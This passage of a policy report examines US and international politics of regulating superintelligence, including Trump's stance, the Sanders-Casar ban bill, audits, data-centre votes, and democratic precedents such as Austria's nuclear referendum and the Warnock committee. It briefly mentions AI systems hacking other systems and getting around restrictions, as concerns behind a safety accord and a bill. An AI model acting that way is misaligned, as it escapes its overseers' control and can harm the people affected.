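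Signature counts can also understate agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, said many AI safety groups agreed privately but feared losing relationships or funding. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available AI models, thinks Anthropic is seeking power but found the statement "too strong for my taste".

The statement did not stop the share sale. Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale. Investors may not have believed the charge, or they may have thought a company racing to build self-improving AI would be very profitable.

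### Whether campaigners manufacture alarm

Critics say that campaigners create public fear more than they report it. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make this charge most fully in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper from the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. They accuse prominent campaigners of inflating threats to frighten the public and politicians into extreme measures. Their leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international moratorium. They say news outlets make things worse by competing for the most frightening headline, so that extinction crowds out other risks. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics of AI argue calmly, but they worry that panic leads to rules that prevent useful inventions.

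Campaigners answer that the warnings come from the people who know the technology best. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes the scientists who warn of extinction as "neither outsiders nor doom mongers". It cites Hinton and Bengio, and adds that the heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly acknowledged the same risk. This is a good reply to the suggestion that campaigners invented the danger, but it does not show that they are right about its size or that every measure they propose is worthwhile.

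The charge also holds only if the campaigns worked, and the evidence that they did is weak. In 2018, before most of these campaigns existed, more Americans already expected high-level machine intelligence to harm humanity than to help it. By late 2025, three years of prominent warnings after ChatGPT's release had produced no mass movement, which is why Trippenbach and colleagues looked for better messages. Fear of extinction did rise between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and campaigners may have contributed to this. But the largest recent shift in American opinion was against local data centres, often for reasons unrelated to extinction.

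## How elected politicians have responded

Politicians see the same polls as campaigners but respond to them in very different ways. President Trump tells Americans that their fears about AI are exaggerated. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have written a bill in response to those fears. Other members of Congress want testing and audits without a halt. Many state and local politicians have acted on data centres, which affect voters more directly. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting superintelligence.

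### Trump's case against slowing down

The day after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the warnings were overblown. He blamed "negative forces", without saying who they were (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next morning he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. He added that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026).

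Trump urged Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose", his name for data centres, which put him at odds with many of his own voters. In an Annenberg poll, 54% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken the following week, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

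Trump's statement was odd seven weeks before the midterms if, as Stimson and colleagues argue, politicians adjust to public opinion before an election. He cannot run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than most politicians. But House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had a very thin majority to defend, said almost the same thing. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that he wanted companies to take the lead on safety.

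David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, wrote to the company heads' point that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should "go ahead" and stop pretending that they needed permission. He also suspected a selfish motive, since a company could face enormous lawsuits if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. Telling companies to go ahead is a fair challenge to an executive who asks for a law while training his next model. But Sacks ignores the reason executives give for wanting a law, which is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

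Trump has been more open to oversight than to a slowdown. In July, after the Hugging Face hack, he said "We're looking at controls", but he did not want them to put America second to China, according to *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). On 29 September he hosted the heads of the leading companies for lunch at the White House and announced their voluntary safety accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

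The accord is one page long and has no penalties. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding" (transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle*, 2026). As Basu reported, the text mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei signed it but called it "a start". Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

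The accord gave voters some of the outside oversight they ask for in surveys. It came five weeks before the election, which fits the idea that Trump was anticipating voters' reactions. But it also followed a string of security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic that any president would have had to address.

### The race with China

Trump's main argument is that "whoever wins AI, wins". On this view, the country with the best AI will dominate the others, the United States is ahead, and a slowdown would let China overtake it. The argument implies that a slowdown would leave the voters who want one worse off.

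Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a late-June survey of 3,488 adults in which 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. In AP-NORC's September poll, far more people gave high importance to keeping AI under human control than to competing with China.

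The argument appeals most to Trump's supporters. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. So did 56% of people aged 65 and over, compared with 26% of those under 30. Trump could therefore fail to persuade the country as a whole and still please many of the people he most needs to turn out.

But few Americans believe that their country is ahead. Only 12% told Pew that the United States was more advanced than China, while 36% said China was more advanced, 18% called the two about equal and 33% were not sure. Even among Republicans, more people thought China was ahead than thought the United States was. Someone who thinks China is ahead might want the United States to speed up, or might conclude that the race is lost. Pew did not ask whether people would accept a slower pace at home if it helped China, so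 its survey cannot show which view is more common.

Trump's claim in January that the United States was "leading China by a lot" also weakens his case for speed, because a larger lead gives the country more time to make AI safe. A country that is two years ahead can pause for six months and still be in front, unlike one that is three months ahead. In *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, Tuquero (2026) rated the claim half true, because Chinese models were only a few months behind, although America had a commanding lead in chips.

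His argument is strongest if America's lead is small and China does not join a slowdown. In that case, it is a serious objection to America stopping alone. It is weaker against an agreement that includes China, or against safety rules that barely delay anyone.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed the central definition in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act between announcing it on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. In their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is a higher bar,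 but still lower than the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to beat the best humans at nearly everything.

A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion addresses the public's fear of losing control more directly than a comparison with human ability does. But it would be hard to apply, because nobody can safely test it directly. Regulators would have to infer the ability from smaller tests, and experts would disagree about what the results meant.

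The bill bans superintelligence and also covers six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, whether for sale or for use inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) gives the first trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

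The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause on the most advanced AI would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would therefore stop work on nearly every leading model, but it would miss some capable ones because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations.

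The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

The department would monitor the most capable systems from development onwards, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise the department. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements against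 superintelligence abroad and to use tools such as export controls to prevent it.

Some of the people building AI support the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

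### Objections to the definitions, and a narrower ban

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill punishes systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done, and argues that it would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost exactly the first trait on their list of banned traits. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so an engineer who knew of a serious risk that a model had a banned trait and carried on anyway could be guilty without intending to break the law.

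The first objection is weak on its own, since governments also ban people from storing explosives at home before any harm occurs. The second matters more because it creates a problem within the bill. If today's leading models already have a precursor trait, the permanent ban covers them and would still apply after the temporary pause ends. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities may offer a solution, but a company can't easily remove a model's skill at AI research without making it worse at ordinary programming.

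The full text of the proposal was not yet public when Data for Progress polled voters in September, so those who backed it could not have known how much its list of precursor traits would cover.

Gary Marcus, who wants strong regulation and later signed the statement against Anthropic, criticised the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone. He noticed that Sanders asked only for a pause when promoting the bill online, and called this the "defensible subset". The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would take effect without them.

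Sanders wanted the issue in the midterm campaign. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says the bill, even if it never passes, is a sign that he sees an audience for much more aggressive policy. Bills with no chance of passing often show other politicians how much support an idea attracts and make milder proposals look moderate.

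After the election Casar began to promote a milder proposal himself. In early November, a day after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" to ban it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The ban would apply until people had better control of the technology, and conditional bans like this poll better than other kinds.

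A skinny bill would avoid arguments about what counts as superintelligence, but it would need a good definition of self-improvement. The existing bill uses that term only once and never defines it. AI already writes much of the code for its successors, so Congress would have to decide when an engineer's assistant becomes an automated researcher. Amodei's proposal to limit the speed of self-improvement would avoid the need for that distinction but require a way to measure speed. Even a short law of either kind would restrict the work that the leading companies now value most.

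### Voluntary testing, audits and the fight over state laws

Trump's main measure on AI safety before the accord was an executive order that he nearly abandoned. On 21 May he called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony because he did not want to do anything that might hinder America's lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models and gave the government early access to those with advanced hacking abilities.

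Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the signing of the order as a victory for Trump's chief of staff, Treasury secretary and cyber director over Sacks, who had tried to stop it. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the order a mistake that prepared the way for a licensing system, and objected that the administration had classified the details of how it would work. A second directive, on national security, followed on 6 June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two directives as a turn towards caution after Trump had placed few restrictions on companies.

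Public opinion probably had little to do with this change. The officials who won the argument were responsible for finance, security and running the White House, and the order dealt mostly with hacking, not with the loss of privacy and jobs that worries voters most. The order also came before the summer's worst incidents. The public may still have benefited, since a government that has tested a model knows more about what to regulate.

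Members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI models for dangerous behaviour. Companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization", according to the text published by Congress.wiki. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025 and has made no recorded progress since.

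The most detailed proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a 269-page draft released in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It puts rules for the most advanced AI first. Developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would check whether a company was following its own safety plan and whether that plan was good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The draft gave the auditors no power to enforce their advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would make companies follow it. The federal testing centre, CAISI, would receive $100 million a year and license the auditors.

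Of all the proposals in Congress, this one comes closest to the mandatory standards that were more popular than either a ban or no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. It drew criticism for a pre-emption clause, which would override state laws by barring states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models. Critics feared that the clause would cancel some child-safety laws without replacing them, and several AI safety groups opposed the draft.

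States have acted where Congress has not. California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and Illinois lawmakers have passed a bill that adds outside audits. Trump wants a single federal standard. In a December 2025 post quoted by Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*, he wrote "There must be only One Rulebook", because companies could not be expected to seek 50 approvals. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* reports that he has also linked the need for a single standard to competition with China. Some Republicans have disagreed, including Byron Donalds, then the party's leading candidate for governor of Florida.

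Fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. But a single federal set would help the public only if it placed actual requirements on companies. Supporters of the Obernolte and Trahan draft would give up three years of state action to start building a federal system now, because they think waiting for a friendlier Congress would waste time. Opponents answer that only states have passed such laws in the US, so it is risky to stop them in return for a federal system that a later administration might neglect.

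### Votes on data centres

Although a town council cannot ban superintelligence, it can refuse planning permission for a data centre. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against data centres almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

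These results are binding decisions by voters, so they are stronger evidence of opinion about data centres than a poll would be, but they are weak evidence of opinion about superintelligence. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and someone who likes AI might still vote against a noisy data centre that raises the price of power. The places that voted were also not a random sample, since measures reach the ballot where local opposition is already organised.

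Some voters probably objected partly to AI itself, but the AI Policy Institute's June survey suggests that AI safety rules would not satisfy most objectors. A company that loses a vote in one town can usually build in another, so local bans may change where developers train their models more than whether they do.

One federal bill connects the two issues. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to new data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) presents the halt as a pause to protect humanity. The bill's text, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), would keep the halt in place until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The bill is meant to use the unpopularity of data centres to force action on a less visible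 danger. But someone who wants no data centres at all would have no reason to welcome an AI law that ended the halt.

State politicians have mostly treated data centres as a local nuisance or a question of cost. By June, New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on data centres, and the governor of Illinois had suspended tax breaks for them. Labour unions, whose members build data centres, helped defeat bills to restrict the centres in Illinois and three other states. Republicans on a House committee suggested that China was stirring up the opposition, and Trump later suggested much the same. He also responded to local anger by saying that rich technology companies would make "massive contributions" to communities.

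### Whether AI moved votes in the midterms

The economy and the state of democracy were the top issues in the exit polls, which suggests that few people voted mainly on AI. The polls also found wide opposition to local data centres, but that does not show that it decided anyone's vote. For example, someone who voted Democratic because of prices may also have disliked data centres.

The election results alone cannot show whether AI changed how people voted, because other causes could explain any swing against Republicans. Roytburg noted in September that Trump's approval was near the low point of his presidency, petrol prices had risen 44% since the start of the war with Iran, and only a quarter of Americans supported that war. To show that AI had an effect, a researcher would need to compare similar districts that differed in how much the candidates talked about it, or interview the same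 people before and after a campaign.

The ballot measures offer the clearest test of whether people would act on the issue, because people voted on data centres separately from any candidate. They rejected the data centres. A member of Congress might reasonably conclude that concern about AI can lead voters to block a company's project but probably won't lead them to vote a politician out of office.

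### Britain, the European Union and Canada

British ministers face far fewer obstacles to passing a law than American ones, but they have not regulated superintelligence either. In July 2024 the new Labour government, which had a large majority in the House of Commons, promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. ControlAI's poll six months later found 87% support for a safety regime, but the government had published no such bill by the end of 2025. *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models with the developers' agreement.

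The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. Unlike the pause, the Act lets developers keep working on such models, but it requires them to test the models, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. In June the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to help enforce the Act, according to Transformer.

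The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT made superintelligence a familiar subject, so public fear of it did not produce the Act. Europe has not turned against AI, and the Commission unveiled a plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in the same week that it appointed the panel. At about the same time, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced an AI strategy that promised 250,000 jobs by 2031 and included a C$500 million fund for Canadian AI companies.

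Among people in 15 large economies, Americans were the least willing to support building AI data centres, with 26% in favour. Yet the United States has weaker national rules on AI than the European Union. Support for data centres is a poor measure of support for regulation, but the comparison suggests that institutions affect what becomes law at least as much as public opinion does.

### Why large majorities have produced little law

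Members of Congress can safely spend their limited time on prices and health care, mainly because few people vote on AI. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's survey put it among their top two issues.

American law-making also gives opponents many chances to stop a bill. To become law, a bill normally needs the approval of a committee in each chamber, a majority in the House, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. A hypothetical popular bill with a 70% chance of getting past each of just four independent obstacles would have about a 24% chance of becoming law. In reality the obstacles are connected, because a president who opposes a bill can persuade his party to block it much earlier. The Sanders and Casar bill faced this problem in a Republican Congress.

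The Obernolte and Trahan draft shows that a moderate bill with sponsors from both parties can also stall. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and Republican leaders were also sceptical. Both sides could block the bill without telling voters they opposed safety rules, by objecting to the pre-emption clause or saying they wanted a better bill.

Campaign money gives politicians another reason to hold back from regulating AI. In addition to the super PACs' spending on congressional races, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that they bought Trump's position, which he also defends on grounds of national rivalry. Nor is the industry united against regulation, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for mandatory rules. But voters who distrust AI companies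 may also distrust a law that those companies support. Vice President JD Vance called the requests a "Trojan horse" for companies that want to write rules in their own favour, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that only the largest developers could afford the lawyers and safety teams that regulation requires.

Neither party has earned a reputation for handling superintelligence well. A party gains by raising an issue on which voters trust it more than its opponents, as Democrats have often done with health care. On AI, each party is divided. Hawley wants mandatory testing while Trump prefers voluntary promises, and Sanders wants a ban while Trahan wants audits. These divisions let politicians find allies across party lines, as Casar hopes to do, but they also mean that a voter who wants limits on superintelligence can't be sure of getting them from either party.

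## How a democracy could decide when the public is split

The United States has not yet acted even on the AI rules that most of its voters support. An even split over whether anyone should build superintelligence would be harder to settle. For example, in a democracy with at least one leading AI developer, 45% of voters might want to permit superintelligence under licence, 45% might want to forbid it and 10% might be unsure. Democracies have handled comparable disputes through party competition, referendums, expert commissions and panels of citizens chosen by lot.

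Doing nothing would also settle the matter, in a way neither side wants. Developers are allowed to build whatever the law does not forbid, so a deadlock would let them build superintelligence without a licence.

### Leaving it to the parties

In the 1940s and 1950s the economists Duncan Black and Anthony Downs worked out why two parties competing for votes should end up near the middle of public opinion. Their argument assumes that voters can be ranked by how strict a policy they want, and that each votes for the party whose position is closer to their own. The median voter is the one with equal numbers on either side. If one party offers what the median voter wants and the other offers something stricter, the first party wins the median voter and everyone who wants a looser policy, which makes a majority. By the same reasoning, the first party also wins if the other offers something looser.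 Each party therefore gains by moving towards the median.

In the imagined country the median voter is one of the unsure 10%. If these voters want a compromise, both parties should try to win them over, perhaps by proposing a conditional ban. But unsure voters may have no preferred AI policy and vote on other issues, such as petrol prices, in which case neither party gains much by moving towards the middle.

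The argument also depends on everyone caring equally about the issue. Suppose that 6% of the people who would forbid superintelligence would switch parties over it, but only 2% of those who would license it. A party that backed a ban would gain 2.7 points (6% of 45) and lose 0.9 (2% of 45). A small group that cares strongly can outweigh a larger one with other priorities, and donors can have the same effect by giving money.

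Primaries pull parties away from the middle too. A national split of 45/45/10 could arise if 60% of one party's supporters want a ban and 30% want a licence, while those shares are reversed in an equally large party. The median primary voter would then want a ban in the first party and a licence in the second. A candidate in a safe seat can realistically lose only in the primary, and so will probably take the side that wins it.

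Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States between the late 1980s and 2008. In 1988 the Republican George H. W. Bush campaigned on fighting the greenhouse effect, and as president he signed the UN climate treaty of 1992. In the late 1990s about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By then the parties' leaders were moving apart on the issue. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required real cuts in emissions, and its best-known champion was Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president. Oil and coal companies and conservative think tanks spent years casting doubt on the science and stressing the cost of cutting emissions. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats but only about two-fifths of Republicans told Gallup that the effects had begun.

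Some Republican politicians still supported climate action. John McCain promised a cap on emissions when he ran for president in 2008. But the next year only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to create one, and in 2010 Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman who favoured a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin. He had also angered voters by supporting the bank bailout, but few other Republicans wanted to risk taking his position on climate. In 2022 Congress passed its largest climate law without one Republican vote.

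This is party sorting, in which the two parties' supporters come to hold opposite views on an issue. On climate, it seems to have started with leaders and interest groups and then spread to voters, as Zaller's theory of elite cues would predict. On AI, the most likely trigger is a presidential nominee who makes superintelligence a personal cause. Trump has already embraced the word, and if a Democrat ran against him or his successor on a promise to ban superintelligence, voters who had never considered the issue would have an easy way to pick a side. A close party-line vote in Congress could do the same for politicians. For now, each party is divided, and AI money has gone to candidates of both, whereas oil and coal interests heavily favored one party.

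If the parties in the imagined country did not take opposite sides on superintelligence, they would probably offer similar, vague compromises, and officials would settle the details. If they did, policy would change with the government, and party leaders, primary voters and donors would decide which options voters had. Losers would usually accept the result because they could win next time, but this is only reassuring if the policy can be reversed. Suppose each side has an even chance at every election, and any government that favours licences stays in power long enough for a developer to finish building a superintelligent system. A ban would then have a one-in-eight chance of surviving three elections (½ × ½ × ½). Taking turns is fair when each side can undo what the other did, but here it would favour the side that wants licences, because the effects of its policy might be permanent.

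### A vote on one question

Austria asked its voters whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The main parties, the unions and the employers had all backed the plant. Bayer reports in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that in the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favoured it and over 30% were indifferent. Local protests grew into a national movement in 1975 and 1976. The government responded with public debates, believing that people objected because they knew too little. Opponents filled the halls, loudly rejected the experts' claims to authority and got national news coverage.

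The conservative People's Party, then in opposition, saw a chance to return to office. It withdrew its support for the plant in 1977, according to the House of Austrian History, although many of its members, especially in industry, still wanted it. In the summer of 1978 its leader, Josef Taus, decided to support nuclear power in principle, but only once the safety questions were answered. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats could now open the plant alone and take all the blame if something went wrong, or they could hold a referendum, which Kreisky had rejected until then.

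Polls pointed to a comfortable win for the plant. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against it and 49.5% for it, a difference of about 30,000 votes on a turnout of 64%.

Geography explains part of the result. In Vorarlberg, where people had spent years fighting a planned reactor just across the Swiss border, 84% voted no. Industrial centres tended to vote yes and farming areas no. But Bayer thinks the parties mattered most. The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences, and many of them stayed at home in districts that it dominated. He thinks the party's many supporters of nuclear power would have tipped the vote if it had asked them to turn out. Days before the vote, Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, writes that the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition.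 A no vote may therefore have been a vote against Kreisky, against reactors or both.

The referendum result stood even after public opinion turned against it. In December 1978 parliament unanimously banned nuclear power, and the following May Kreisky, who had just lost the referendum, won his party's best result since the war. The owners mothballed the plant. In the early 1980s opinion swung clearly back towards opening it, and in March 1985 the Social Democrats tried to call a second referendum. Parliament voted 91 to 90 in favour, but the proposal needed a two-thirds majority and fell about 30 votes short. A year later the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and within days leading politicians from both main parties gave up on Zwentendorf for good.

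Müller argues in *Austria* that the parties changed position several times in response to public opinion, trading off their policy goals against votes or office. The referendum therefore took the decision away from the parties only briefly. But it changed the procedure, because both big parties accepted that only another popular vote could overturn the result.

In the imagined country, the government or parliament would write the referendum question, and its wording could decide the result, as it does in polls. Turnout could also decide it. If 70% of those who favour licences voted, 64% of those who favour a ban did and the unsure stayed at home, licences would win by 52% to 48% without anyone changing their mind. The United States could hold such a referendum only state by state, because its Constitution does not provide for a national one.

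The losing side in Austria's nuclear referendum obeyed the result and then campaigned for another vote. Losing was easy to tolerate because the plant was still standing and could be opened later. People who think superintelligence could kill their children would not regard a 50.5% vote as permission to build it. A country could require a larger majority, say 60%, before allowing something it may be unable to undo. But if 45% were in favour, 45% opposed and 10% undecided, this rule would give the opponents a veto, so the two sides would first fight over the threshold.

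### A commission that draws a line

Britain used a committee to settle a dispute in which each side thought the other morally wrong. The birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), raised the new question of what scientists could do with spare embryos. Some people held that human life deserves full protection from the moment of fertilisation. Others thought an early embryo had little or no moral status, and that research could reduce infertility and miscarriage. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It received evidence from about 300 experts and organisations, and 695 letters and submissions from the public (Cavaliere, 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*).

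The committee asked what law people with opposed beliefs could live under, rather than trying to decide when a person begins. It looked for a day in the embryo's development when research would have to stop. Members considered the fifth day, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb, and the eleventh, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, proposed the fourteenth. At about that point a faint line called the primitive streak appears, from which the spinal cord later develops, and after it the embryo can no longer split into twins. The sixteen members chose the streak as their marker at a meeting on 9 November 1983, according to *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019).

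Few people had believed in a 14-day limit beforehand. Three members of the committee rejected embryo research outright and refused to endorse that part of the report. Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since an embryo hardly changes between day 13 and day 15, and accused Warnock of dodging the main question. Cavaliere thinks the charge of arbitrariness misses the point, because the committee's job was to keep the public's trust, not to find the most consistent moral theory.

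Parliament took six years to act on the report, apart from quickly banning commercial surrogacy, on which Hansard (1988), the official record of debates, notes a clear early consensus. There was no such consensus on embryo research, and The Scientist reported that earlier votes suggested four in five MPs wanted the embryo to have full human rights. Ministers then offered MPs two alternatives, research under strict limits or a ban. Because research without limits was not an option, Warnock's compromise became the more permissive choice. On 23 April 1990 MPs voted by conscience and rejected a ban by 366 to 195, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*.

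Warnock told an interviewer that her proposals got through Parliament only because they set a definite limit of 14 days, with a criminal penalty for exceeding it, BioEdge reports. She also credited the delay, which gave the public time to get used to the idea, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Scientists also had reason to accept the limit, since it barely restricted their work. Until 2016 they could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days. After two teams reached 12 or 13 days, some researchers and ethicists began asking for a longer limit. By then, more than a dozen countries had put the 14-day rule into law.

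A commission on superintelligence would answer to whoever appointed it and wrote its terms of reference. In the imagined country, it would probably propose licensing development up to a defined level of capability and making it a crime to go further. That level would be hard to define because OpenAI and Anthropic cannot yet agree on how to measure a model's capability, whereas embryologists agreed on when the primitive streak appears. If developers were already close to the limit, it would also start to constrain them within months, so they would lobby against it from the start.

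The compromise would divide the gains less evenly than Warnock's did. Each embryo that researchers leave alone is a separate gain for people who want to protect embryos, so a partial limit gave them part of what they wanted. With superintelligence, most of the danger and most of the benefit may come with the last step, so opponents would get nearly everything or nothing, depending on whether the limit ruled out that step. The commission could still offer the licensing side the use of all weaker systems and a date for reviewing the limit. Parliament could later move the limit by an ordinary vote, which might reassure one side and worry the other.

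### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a small group, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, that hears evidence for several days and writes recommendations. A deliberative poll asks a larger sample the same questions before and after discussions, so researchers can measure how opinions change. DemocracyNext, which promotes such methods, counts over 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide and acknowledges that they are slow, costly and hard to scale up.

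The best-documented example on AI is a forum Meta ran with Stanford University in October 2023 on how chatbots should behave. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, asked who would be willing to take part, and assigned the volunteers either to deliberate or to a control group that answered the same two surveys without deliberating. Over one weekend, 1,545 people met by video in small groups. An automated moderator managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people and intervened when someone was rude. The groups discussed 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, and sent questions to panels of experts with competing views.

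| Share saying AI has a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These are raw changes, not adjusted for any change in the control group. In Spain and the United States, the share agreeing that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by over 11 points, so participants did not simply become more enthusiastic. Self-selection is a weakness of the design. The American participants came from an opt-in panel, only a third of those interviewed were interested, and about 41% of those invited took part. Meta also chose the countries and paid for a discussion about products like its own.

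Swiss organisers recruited more carefully but ended with a far smaller group. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they wrote to 7,000 randomly drawn addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to correct for age, sex, education and politics. In November 2025 the group produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office. It summed up its view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on what AI systems may decide alone. The lottery could correct for the volunteers' education, but not for whatever made about one in 40 of those contacted willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

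Neither event had the power to decide anything. South Korea went further in 2017, when the public was divided over two partly built nuclear reactors that the new president, Moon Jae-in, had promised to cancel. Work had stopped with less than a third of the construction done and about $1.4 billion spent. A state commission surveyed some 20,000 people and picked 500 of them to study material prepared by organisations on both sides, The Diplomat (2017) reports. After a month, 471 took part in the final survey. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that they favoured finishing the reactors by 59.5% to 40.5%. Moon accepted the result, although he had campaigned against the reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

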